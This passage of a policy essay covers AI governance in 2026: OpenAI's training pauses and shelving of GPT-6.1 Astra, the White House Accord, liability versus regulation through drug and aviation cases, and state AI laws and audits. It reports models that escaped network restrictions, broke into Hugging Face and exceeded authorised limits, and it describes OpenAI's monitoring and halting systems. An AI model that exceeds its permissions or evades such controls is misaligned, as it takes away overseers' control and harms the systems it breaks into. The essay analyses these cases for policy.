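| OpenAI stops reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks and puts its largest planned run on hold (August) | The break-in at Hugging Face and the first results on Astra | "Great cost and delays", with no figure | OpenAI's own account |
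| OpenAI stops training and testing its most capable models for 11 days (September) | A model in training got past its network restrictions | A competitive cost, with no figure | OpenAI's own account |
| OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | Delayed or lost sales, amount unknown | That the model was not on sale, but not how it did in the tests |
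| Anthropic delays the pretraining of new models by six weeks | Not a safety incident, according to Anthropic | Unknown | Anthropic's own account |

The September pause followed an incident on the 20th. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's later account, describes how a research model in training gained limited internet access. OpenAI had spent the previous weeks introducing controls meant to prevent this. These were still incomplete in August, and the incident shows that at least one gap remained a month later.

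The public first heard about GPT-6.1 Astra from the press. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed the Wall Street Journal's story on 28 September. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI discussed its decision to shelve the model and said its new safety procedures would slow releases.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, is the strongest evidence in this section that a developer will give up revenue for safety. The model had not yet harmed customers or anyone else, and its faults had appeared only in OpenAI's own tests. But customers might soon have noticed these faults, because a business doesn't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Concern about sales could therefore explain part of the decision.

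The pauses in training are harder to explain that way. OpenAI's reported revenue kept growing after the break-in, so there is no sign that departing customers forced it to stop. It may have feared regulators, lawsuits or another break-in, or its managers may simply have been alarmed. All of OpenAI's pauses came after something had gone wrong or a test had produced a worrying result. If Anthropic's explanation is accurate, its six-week delay is the only exception.

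Some of the costs are ongoing. OpenAI now uses automated systems to monitor its most capable models during training and tests, which it estimates takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. In August OpenAI aimed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, after which staff had another 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm or stop the work. By November it had a system that could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to, according to IT之家.

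The pauses were short, and outsiders could not verify them. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it accepted this without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. Competitors could read that OpenAI had stopped training for 11 days, but they could not see into its data centres to confirm this. They could not confirm Anthropic's six-week pause either, since only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have started. Competitors have little reason to match a pause they can't verify.

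Astra is also an example of a company applying a rule it wrote itself. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. In August OpenAI had not yet decided that Astra was Critical, and it allowed work that met its new security rules to continue. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first Critical model and described the safeguards for releasing it.

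This may well have been responsible. OpenAI had also said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate Astra's hacking abilities before release. But the halt was supposed to last only until OpenAI had specified its own safeguards, so OpenAI could end it without any outsider agreeing that the safeguards were good enough.

### The White House Accord

By mid-September the heads of several AI companies, including Dario Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, were asking for more government oversight. President Trump opposed them and called efforts to limit the technology a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement.

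Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. A later Associated Press report names Altman instead of Brockman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the meeting but did not sign, although both companies had joined the 2023 commitments.

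The accord asks each company for four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and that keep them from breaking into other people's systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- a committee of independent board members that receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems

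OpenAI already had versions of the internal controls and the board committee. The outside auditor is the most important addition, because the 2025 framework let OpenAI decide when a model needed outside testing. The auditor is also supposed to check whether the safeguards work. That is more ambitious than the certification of American chemical companies, which covered only how they managed their plants.

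But the accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies are to work out standards and best practices among themselves at regular meetings. Wang and her colleagues had recommended that future commitments state precisely what a company must do and what evidence would show it had done so, but the accord leaves most of that for later.

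It also has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text allows for its measures to become law later, but a company could ignore it without breaking any rule or paying a fine. An executive order issued the same day does bind government agencies, requiring them to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law permits and to propose a federal definition within 60 days.

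The accord was still voluntary after the November elections, when an Associated Press report on WPXI described Trump as encouraging "self-policing". Members of Congress were circulating bills that would require independent evaluations and incident reporting, but had not agreed on which ideas to pass. In November OpenAI also began to admit outside assessors from four organisations, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This is a check of the kind the accord describes.

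Altman and Brockman have since proposed common rules for the whole industry. InfoCom reported on 1 December that they want to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities and to require every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models cross an agreed threshold. They argue that common standards would stop careful companies from losing ground to careless ones. The proposal is essentially a safety framework shared by all developers, and it would remove Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge. But they do not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would have.

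They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss some improvements, such as those from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI has published its own models' scores to help establish a common measure, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

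## Approval, licensing and inspection by outside bodies

Somebody would have to enforce the limits that Altman and Brockman propose for AI. For drugs, airliners and nuclear reactors, a public agency enforces the rules, and a company cannot sell the drug or start the reactor until the agency approves it. Such an agency can prevent harm that no company could afford to pay for. But it also costs money, delays good products and sometimes approves bad ones, so it makes sense only for some products.

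### Choosing between lawsuits and inspectors

Shavell's 1984 test for choosing between liability and safety regulation, applied earlier to the chemical plant, has four questions: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it would escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. A company usually knows its own product best, but an agency may know more when the evidence comes from many companies or from research that no single company would fund. The table applies the four questions to three products.

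| | Faulty toaster | New drug | Nuclear reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more? | The maker | The maker, but nobody knows much before large trials | The operator knows its plant, while the regulator sees the incidents at every plant |
| Could the company pay? | Nearly always | Perhaps not, if millions of people take the drug | Not for the worst accidents |
| Would it escape a lawsuit? | Rarely, after a kitchen fire | Often, if the side effect is a common illness | Not for a meltdown, but often for cancers years later |
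| What would checking cost? | A lot, because there are thousands of cheap appliances | A lot per drug, but there are few new drugs each year | A lot per plant, but there are few plants |
| Better main tool | Liability | Approval before sale | A licence and regular inspection |

Shavell thinks that societies broadly follow this pattern in practice, using lawsuits for ordinary accidents and regulation for major hazards to health and the environment.

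The test doesn't assign weights to its answers, which can conflict. A reactor's operator knows its plant better than any inspector, which favours liability, but it could not pay for a meltdown, which favours regulation. Shavell's model from the same period shows how liability and regulation can work together in such cases. The agency sets a minimum that every company must meet, including those that could never pay damages. Liability then gives the companies that can pay a reason to do more if they know their own plant is unusually dangerous. Because liability adds this incentive, the agency can set a lower minimum than it would need without liability.

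### How a drug gets approved

Requiring approval before sale puts the burden of proof on the company. A patient who sues over an injury has to show that the drug caused it, so the company wins if the evidence is unclear. To get a drug approved, the company has to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and that it works, and cannot sell it without that evidence.

The drug is tested in stages, so that only a few people take it while doctors know little about it. After laboratory and animal tests, the company asks the FDA for permission to try the drug on people. The first trials typically involve 20 to 100 people and test for side effects and a safe dose. The next involve up to several hundred patients and give early evidence of whether the drug works. The last usually involve 300 to 3,000 patients and compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The FDA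 can halt a trial at any stage. After the trials, it can approve the drug, restrict its use, ask for more evidence or reject it.

Even large trials can miss rare side effects. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that nobody in a trial of 3,000 will have it. It is also hard to notice when a drug causes extra cases of an illness that is already common. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Liability partly made up for the failure of approval, but only after patients had been harmed, when Merck paid $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits.

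### Thalidomide in the United States

The FDA's most famous success came before it had all of these powers. The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and pregnant women in many countries took it for morning sickness. Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960. Under a 1938 law, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

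Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the FDA, found the evidence of safety inadequate. Each time the company sent more material, she found it incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. In early 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in long-term users of the drug. She then asked for evidence that the drug would not harm a fetus.

That November, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severely shortened limbs in newborns. The drug harmed around 10,000 children worldwide, many of whom died in infancy. The FDA knew of 17 affected children in the United States, where Richardson-Merrell had given doctors over 2.5 million tablets for what it called clinical trials.

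Kelsey did not know about the birth defects when she first objected. Her refusals worked because they gained time for the harm in other countries to reveal the danger. A regulator would get no such warning about a product that went on sale everywhere at once.

Congress passed a stricter law in 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they needed the FDA's approval to sell it. Previously, they could sell a drug if the FDA did not object. Thalidomide was an odd argument for requiring proof of effectiveness, since Kelsey had kept it off the market on safety grounds under the old law.

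### What delay costs

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure what the new law had cost patients. American companies had introduced an average of about 42 drugs with a new active ingredient each year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. From the earlier growth of the market, Peltzman predicted about 41 a year without the law, so he blamed the law for almost the whole fall. After subtracting the money it had saved patients on useless drugs, he estimated their loss as equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their prescription spending.

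Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, perhaps because chemists had already made the easier discoveries. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain in 1978. They found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, which had not passed the same law. This suggests that the law was responsible for a large part of the fall, but not all of it. (Britain also became more cautious after thalidomide, so the comparison may understate the effect of regulation.)

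Peltzman may also have underestimated how many useless drugs there were. He inferred the value of drugs from what people bought, and doctors may keep prescribing a drug that does nothing. When the FDA reviewed 3,443 products from before the new law, it found 1,051 of them ineffective. The law probably deprived patients of some good drugs, but fewer than Peltzman thought, and it removed more bad ones.

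Any agency that can refuse a product can make two kinds of mistake.

| Mistake | Who suffers | Who notices | Can the agency undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It approves a harmful product | Users, and sometimes outsiders | Victims, reporters and legislators | Yes, if withdrawing the product stops the harm |
| It delays or refuses a good product | People whom the product would have helped | Hardly anyone | Yes, but too late for those who died waiting |

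Officials who approve a drug as harmful as thalidomide can expect to explain themselves to Congress, while those who delay a good drug for a year rarely face complaints. An agency therefore tends to be too cautious, just as a company that pays for only part of the harm it causes tends not to be cautious enough. The pressure on officials can change when patients waiting for a drug organise. After AIDS patients protested outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988, the agency sped up its reviews of drugs for deadly diseases.

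The right balance also depends on whether a mistake can be reversed. Suppose a product has a 95% chance of being safe and worth $1 billion a year, and a 5% chance of being dangerous and doing $4 billion of harm a year. One more year of testing would show whether it is safe. Waiting would forgo an expected $950 million in benefits. If the agency could withdraw a dangerous product after a year, the expected harm from immediate approval would be only $200 million, so it should approve. But if nobody could withdraw the product and the harm continued for 20 years, the expected harm would be $4 billion, and the agency should wait.

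An AI model that anyone can download is closer to the product that nobody can withdraw, because the developer can't take back the copies. Even then, waiting helps only if the tests can find the danger. If another year of testing would teach the agency nothing, the delay loses $950 million for no benefit.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In theory, airliners get as much outside checking as drugs. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new design before it can carry passengers. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

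Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, when Airbus was winning orders with a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward, which tended to push the nose up in certain manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that would move the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose back down. It also wanted to sell the MAX as a plane that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if regulators required that training, so it had a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor change.

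The FAA does not have enough engineers to check a whole airliner. The law lets it appoint a manufacturer's employees, still paid by the manufacturer, to do much of the work on its behalf. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing.

In 2016 Boeing made MCAS much more powerful. The original version worked only at high speed and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. The new version also worked at low speed and could repeatedly move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time. The new version relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

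The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn knew only about the original version of MCAS, and they agreed to Boeing's request to leave the system out of the pilots' manual. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, noticed the change to MCAS while using a simulator that November and told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". He did not correct what he had told the FAA. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, FAA flight-test staff knew about the stronger version, but important certification engineers said they did not.

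In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this, but congressional investigators found no evidence that they had told the agency.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor caused MCAS to force down the nose of a Lion Air plane more than 20 times, until the plane crashed into the sea off Indonesia with 189 people on board. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond to such a fault. In December it estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if the software was not corrected, but it let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 the same fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines plane and killed 157 people. China and most other countries grounded the MAX before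 the FAA did on 13 March.

The American grounding of the 737 MAX lasted 20 months, and the affair cost Boeing more than $20 billion. In January 2021 the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA, with $1.77 billion going to airlines, $500 million to the victims' families and $243.6 million to the government as a fine. In 2024, after a panel blew out of another MAX in flight, prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. They reached a new $1.1 billion agreement with the company in 2025, a judge dismissed the charge that November, and no individual went to prison.

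As with the General Motors switch, the expected penalty should have been large enough to deter Boeing, because the victims were easy to identify and the company could pay. An outside check is supposed to help when managers ignore such a penalty. The FAA's check failed before the first crash mainly because it depended on what Boeing chose to disclose. After the first crash, the FAA had its own estimate of the danger and still chose to wait.

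The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX was a serious failure, but it doesn't show that certification is useless. American airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash, from February 2009 to January 2025. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. By then the FAA had also taken back from Boeing the job of approving each new MAX before delivery, and it began to return part of that job in September 2025.

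### Captured regulators and ignorant ones

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions come to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. A rule that keeps out newcomers may be worth a lot of money to each established company but cost each customer only a few cents, so only the companies lobby. Officials may also side with the industry because they hope to work in it or have come to see problems as its engineers do.

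A fully independent regulator can still know too little. Most of what went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX before the first crash looks more like the result of the regulator's ignorance than of its capture by industry, although an agency that relies on a company for information is also easier to influence. The remedies for these two problems overlap, and each remedy has a drawback.

| Problem | Remedy | Drawback |
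|---|---|---|
| Officials hope to work for the industry | A waiting period before they can take such a job | Experts may refuse to join the agency |
| The agency also promotes the industry | Separate agencies, as Congress created for nuclear power in 1974 | The safety agency gets little credit for useful products |
| The company picks and pays its inspector | Somebody else assigns and pays the inspector | The public or the industry has to fund a common pool |
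| The company knows more than the agency | Better-paid staff and a duty to hand over all test results | The agency has to protect trade secrets |

The third remedy has unusually good evidence behind it. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors routinely reported illegal levels as legal. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and re-measured some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories also polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Auditors can also measure smoke and waste water with standard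 equipment, but there is no such standard test for how dangerous an AI model is.

### Should liability or regulation come first for AI?

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they had to, with liability filling the gaps. They rely mainly on two of Shavell's four factors, a company's inability to pay for a catastrophe and its chances of escaping a lawsuit. They add that judges sometimes limit damages simply because the amount is enormous, and that the law develops slowly because parties settle most claims before judgment.

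Van der Merwe and colleagues still want liability after a regulator exists. A court can decide what was careless in a case that no rule covers, and it treats a broken safety rule as strong evidence of negligence. Companies would also find it harder to influence many courts in different states than a single agency, although industries have lobbied to weaken liability law too. But fear of lawsuits could discourage a developer from investigating its own models, much as DuPont put off a health study until somebody sued. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require such investigations, or count them in the developer's favour.

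Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability should be the main way to govern AI. He relies on Shavell's factor of knowledge. Developers understand their models better than any agency does, so a regulator will make some rules too strict and others too lax. Rules are good at making companies adopt known precautions, he argues, but nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI system reliably safe. Strict liability would reward developers for finding out how, whereas negligence would require them only to follow established practices.

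Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability could hold back useful AI, because developers would pay for the harm but receive only part of the benefit. Weil would rather subsidise the benefits directly than excuse companies from paying for part of the harm.

To deal with the limits of a company's assets, Weil would combine the near-miss damages described earlier with compulsory insurance, whose required coverage would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. A jury and a regulator would both have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe, but the jury would have seen how the system failed. This is an advantage only if a smaller accident comes first, as Weil accepts.

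The two positions are closer than they sound. Under Weil's insurance rule, a developer could not release its model unless it found an affordable policy or raised enough money to insure itself. Insurers would then decide what reaches the market, much as the FDA does for drugs, and Weil calls the rule something of a hybrid. He also accepts that some direct regulation may be needed for harms that courts can't handle. In one of his examples, Meta gives away a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, and this pushes OpenAI into a careless release for which no court would make Meta pay.

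Weil is persuasive about detailed rules, which an agency would have to write without knowing what works. The regulator needs to know less for drug approval, because the FDA makes the company produce the evidence rather than telling it how to design the drug. For AI, the difficulty is deciding what evidence would be enough, as Anthropic found when its own tests for biological risk gave ambiguous results. Courts would face the same difficulty. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier doubts that judges have the technical expertise to apply liability to AI consistently, while LawAI answers that he underestimates the limits of federal regulation.

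### The argument of September 2026

The dispute became political when Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace of development. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, replied on 13 September that they were free to slow down without asking anyone. In his post, reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he rejected an approval process that would override product liability, because developers already faced "massive product-liability exposure" if a model enabled a seriously damaging cyberattack. He added that customers already punish models that behave unpredictably.

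In August, according to Fortune (2026), Sacks had called a proposed regulator a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, because he expected AI models to face long queues too. His objection concerns Shavell's fourth factor, the cost of running the system, and the cost of delay that Peltzman measured. Sacks also relies on the factor of knowledge when he says, in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that developers should explain how to make their products safe, and step aside if they can't.

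He says much less about whether a developer could pay damages or would escape a lawsuit. The damages from a cyberattack like Dean Ball's $5 trillion example would exceed the developer's assets.

Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir and an investor in Anthropic, also said he preferred liability in an interview that Sacks shared on 16 September. His main worry is regulatory capture. The Tribune's *Anthropic investor criticises top tech firms for weaponising AI fear* quotes him as saying later that month that "we don't want an oligopoly that controls all of our policy". Capture is not one of Shavell's four factors, which assume an honest regulator with limited knowledge. The risk of capture is a good reason to keep AI companies from writing the rules or choosing their inspectors, but a weaker reason to have no inspectors, since the same companies can lobby legislatures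 to limit their liability.

The AI researcher Gary Marcus answered the next day in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (2026). He agreed that developers should pay for the damage they cause but denied that this is an argument against regulation, since aviation has both liability and regulation. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, added that cars, planes, drugs and financial services have government standards, verification and incident investigations as well as liability. The investor Mark Cuban asked whom people would trust to apply the existing laws to AI or write new ones.

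Aviation is a fair example of combining liability with direct regulation, though the 737 MAX shows that having both does not guarantee safety. Strict liability can also be imposed before a technology matures. In DT Next's *Product liability*, the law professor Bryan Choi notes that lawmakers applied it to flying in the early days. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, compares Sacks's position with the European Union's strict liability for software. But the EU also regulates AI directly, so its approach supports Marcus's position better than Sacks's.

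Marcus argues mainly that companies may escape lawsuits. He had made the same argument to the US Senate in May 2023, when Senator Josh Hawley suggested that the government simply let people sue AI companies, because agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they oversee. Marcus replied that a lawsuit can take a decade or more, and that existing law has gaps around, for example, misinformation produced on a huge scale.

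Hawley has since supported both liability and regulation, according to Marcus. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* describes a bill he announced at the end of September 2026. The bill would make companies liable for harm done by AI agents they designed recklessly, and users liable for deploying agents recklessly. Recklessness is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness, so this would hold developers to a lower standard than the strict liability Weil wants. The bill would also let prosecutors charge a company that knew its agents could commit crimes and failed to build reasonable safeguards.

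*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay from AI as Normal Technology, argues against government restrictions on which models companies may release and in favor of making society harder to damage. A hospital with well-protected computers is safer whichever model an attacker uses, including an unlicensed foreign model beyond the reach of American courts. But such protection takes years of public investment, and the essay itself describes the federal government as sclerotic and reluctant to pay for it.

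## Laws and audits that apply to AI developers

No American or European law requires AI developers to get approval before releasing a model, as drug companies must before selling a drug. The laws passed so far mostly require developers to publish their safety rules, follow them and report serious incidents. Some add an outside examiner, whose powers vary widely.

| Law | Who examines | Who chooses and pays the examiner | What the examiner can see | Who can stop a release under this law | Largest fine |
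|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer, and the European Commission or its experts | The developer for its own tests, the Commission for the rest | Documents, the model and its source code | The Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | The developer | The developer | The state sees only reports and summaries | Nobody | $1 million per violation |
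| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | The developer | The developer | The state sees only reports and summaries | Nobody, once the developer has filed its paperwork | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | The developer | All the materials the audit needs | Nobody | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | An outside auditor, if the developer wants one | The developer | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Nobody | None for a developer that skips the audit |

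### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which it presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Most leading American developers signed a code of practice that explains these duties in detail, though Meta refused. The code covers harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so it addresses some of the diffuse harm that OpenAI's framework leaves out.

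Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer that refuses access. It can also restrict the sale of a model, or withdraw or recall the model. These powers can stop a release, but the Commission has to find the problem first, because the developer doesn't need its permission to begin selling. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover an accident with an unreleased model, such as one of those that broke into Hugging Face.

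### What a fine is worth to a developer

For a developer with yearly revenue of $50 billion, a 3% fine is $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. The $1 million fine in the American state laws is about ten minutes of revenue.

The state laws address risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. US agencies value preventing one death at $13 million, so 50 deaths come to $650 million. A $1 million fine is a thousandth of the property damage threshold. The largest European fine, $1.5 billion, exceeds both amounts of harm, but it is only 0.03% of the $5 trillion cyberattack that Dean Ball describes.

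But a developer can owe these fines before anyone gets hurt, so managers will also compare them with the cost of obeying. Suppose a developer could save $20 million by skipping some of the tests it promised to run. With a $1.5 billion fine, skipping them would save money on average only if the chance of being fined was below about 1.3%. With a $1 million fine, or the $3 million fine for a second violation, skipping them would save money even if the developer was certain to be fined.

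New York's fines would originally have been $10 million and $30 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how an amendment cut them to a tenth, close to California's level. In the example, the original $30 million would have made a second violation unprofitable if the state was likely to catch it. (An attorney general might count several violations in one case, and a victim's lawyer could use a broken rule as evidence of carelessness, so the real penalty may be higher than the table suggests.)

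### Safety frameworks become law

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Both laws require safety frameworks, which were previously voluntary. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Large developers must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and regularly send the state a summary of any risks they have found in using their models internally.

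New York's attorney general can seek a fine if a large developer breaks its own framework. Outsiders lacked this power when frameworks were voluntary. But the developer still writes the framework, so it can reduce its risk of being fined by promising less. It can also weaken a promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Under this law, Anthropic could have dropped its pledge to pause without being fined.

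New York requires developers to report only critical safety incidents, within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. California allows 15 days for ordinary cases, according to Mondaq. In New York, an incident is critical if it causes catastrophic harm, if somebody dies or is injured after a theft of model weights or a loss of control, or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so only the deception criterion could have applied, and OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed it.

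Smaller developers of frontier models also have to report incidents, but only large developers can be fined for failing to report. This saves start-ups some money, but it puts the least pressure on companies that could never pay for the damage from a disaster.

New York prohibits large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law, 2026) sets the penalty at $1,000 for each day without one. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners and contact details, and contains no evidence that a model is safe.

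### The first compulsory audits

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an outside audit. New York's legislators considered requiring one but left it out of the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois became the first state to require audits when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

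DLA Piper (2026) says the auditor must be independent and suitably experienced, receive all necessary materials, and follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, adds that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer. A summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days and sent to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. The local station The X Radio reported that legislators clarified the auditors' qualifications and the contents of the audit in response to concerns from Anthropic and others. Legislators also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028.

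A California law that the governor signed on 9 September 2026 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", private bodies with expertise in assessing the risks of AI (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). No developer has to hire one. A developer that does may pay it at market rates, but the payment must not depend on the result.

The main legal benefit of such an audit is that the developer can use it as evidence in a later lawsuit. A court may consider the audit but doesn't have to accept it as proof of care. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that under an earlier version of the bill, courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A developer could then have lowered its expected penalty by paying a private body for a certificate that made its victims' cases harder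 to win. Dropping that rule also removed the best commercial reason to ask for an audit.

The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws must first join a public register. Under the conditions listed in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it, and the state can remove auditors who break the rules. An earlier version would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before taking such a job. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of running the system at $5 million to $10 million a year.

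### How an audit would run

An auditor in Illinois would probably start by listing what the developer promised in its framework and what the law requires. The auditor would then ask for test results, monitoring logs, incident records and the minutes of meetings at which managers approved a release. For a few models, the auditor would check whether a worrying test result had led to the promised safeguards. Staff could explain gaps in the records, and the auditor might repeat some of the tests.

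How much an audit finds depends on how much the auditor checks. Suppose a developer ran 2,000 tests and training runs in which models could use tools, and failed to monitor 20 of them. An auditor who examined 50 runs at random would have about a 40% chance of picking at least one unmonitored run. With 200 runs, the chance would be about 88%. Both figures assume that the developer hands over a complete list. If the list omits the unmonitored runs, the auditor will find none of them, however large the sample. Boeing's regulators also lacked complete information when they assessed a version of the MCAS software that Boeing had since changed.

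The auditor can also find that a company fully followed a framework that was too weak. An audit that checks only compliance could then achieve as little as the certification of American chemical plants seems to have achieved.

### What financial auditing suggests

American companies that sell shares to the public have had to hire outside auditors since the 1930s. The company pays the auditor, so an auditor who objects too often may lose the client. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work there. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

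Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. It also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and required independent members of each company's board to choose the auditor. The problem got smaller but didn't disappear. In 2024 the inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 39% of the audits reviewed. The inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the figure for all audits is probably lower.

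California's ban on payment by result would stop a developer from offering an auditor a bonus for a clean report, but not from hiring a more agreeable auditor the next year. There may also be few qualified auditors and only a handful of large developers, so losing one client could hurt an auditor badly. The experiment in Gujarat, where researchers assigned pollution auditors at random and paid them from a common fund, suggests a better arrangement, but none of the American state laws in the table uses it.

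Financial auditors also have detailed, shared rules on what counts as revenue or debt, and they can ask a bank whether the money is there. AI auditors have no comparable rules or checks for deciding whether a model is safe enough. An outside auditor who repeated Anthropic's ambiguous tests for biological risk would presumably find them just as ambiguous. An earlier version of SB 813 would have had a state commission write standards for AI audits, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law instead requires the state to convene working groups to help identify standards, and their members must include engineers from competing AI companies.

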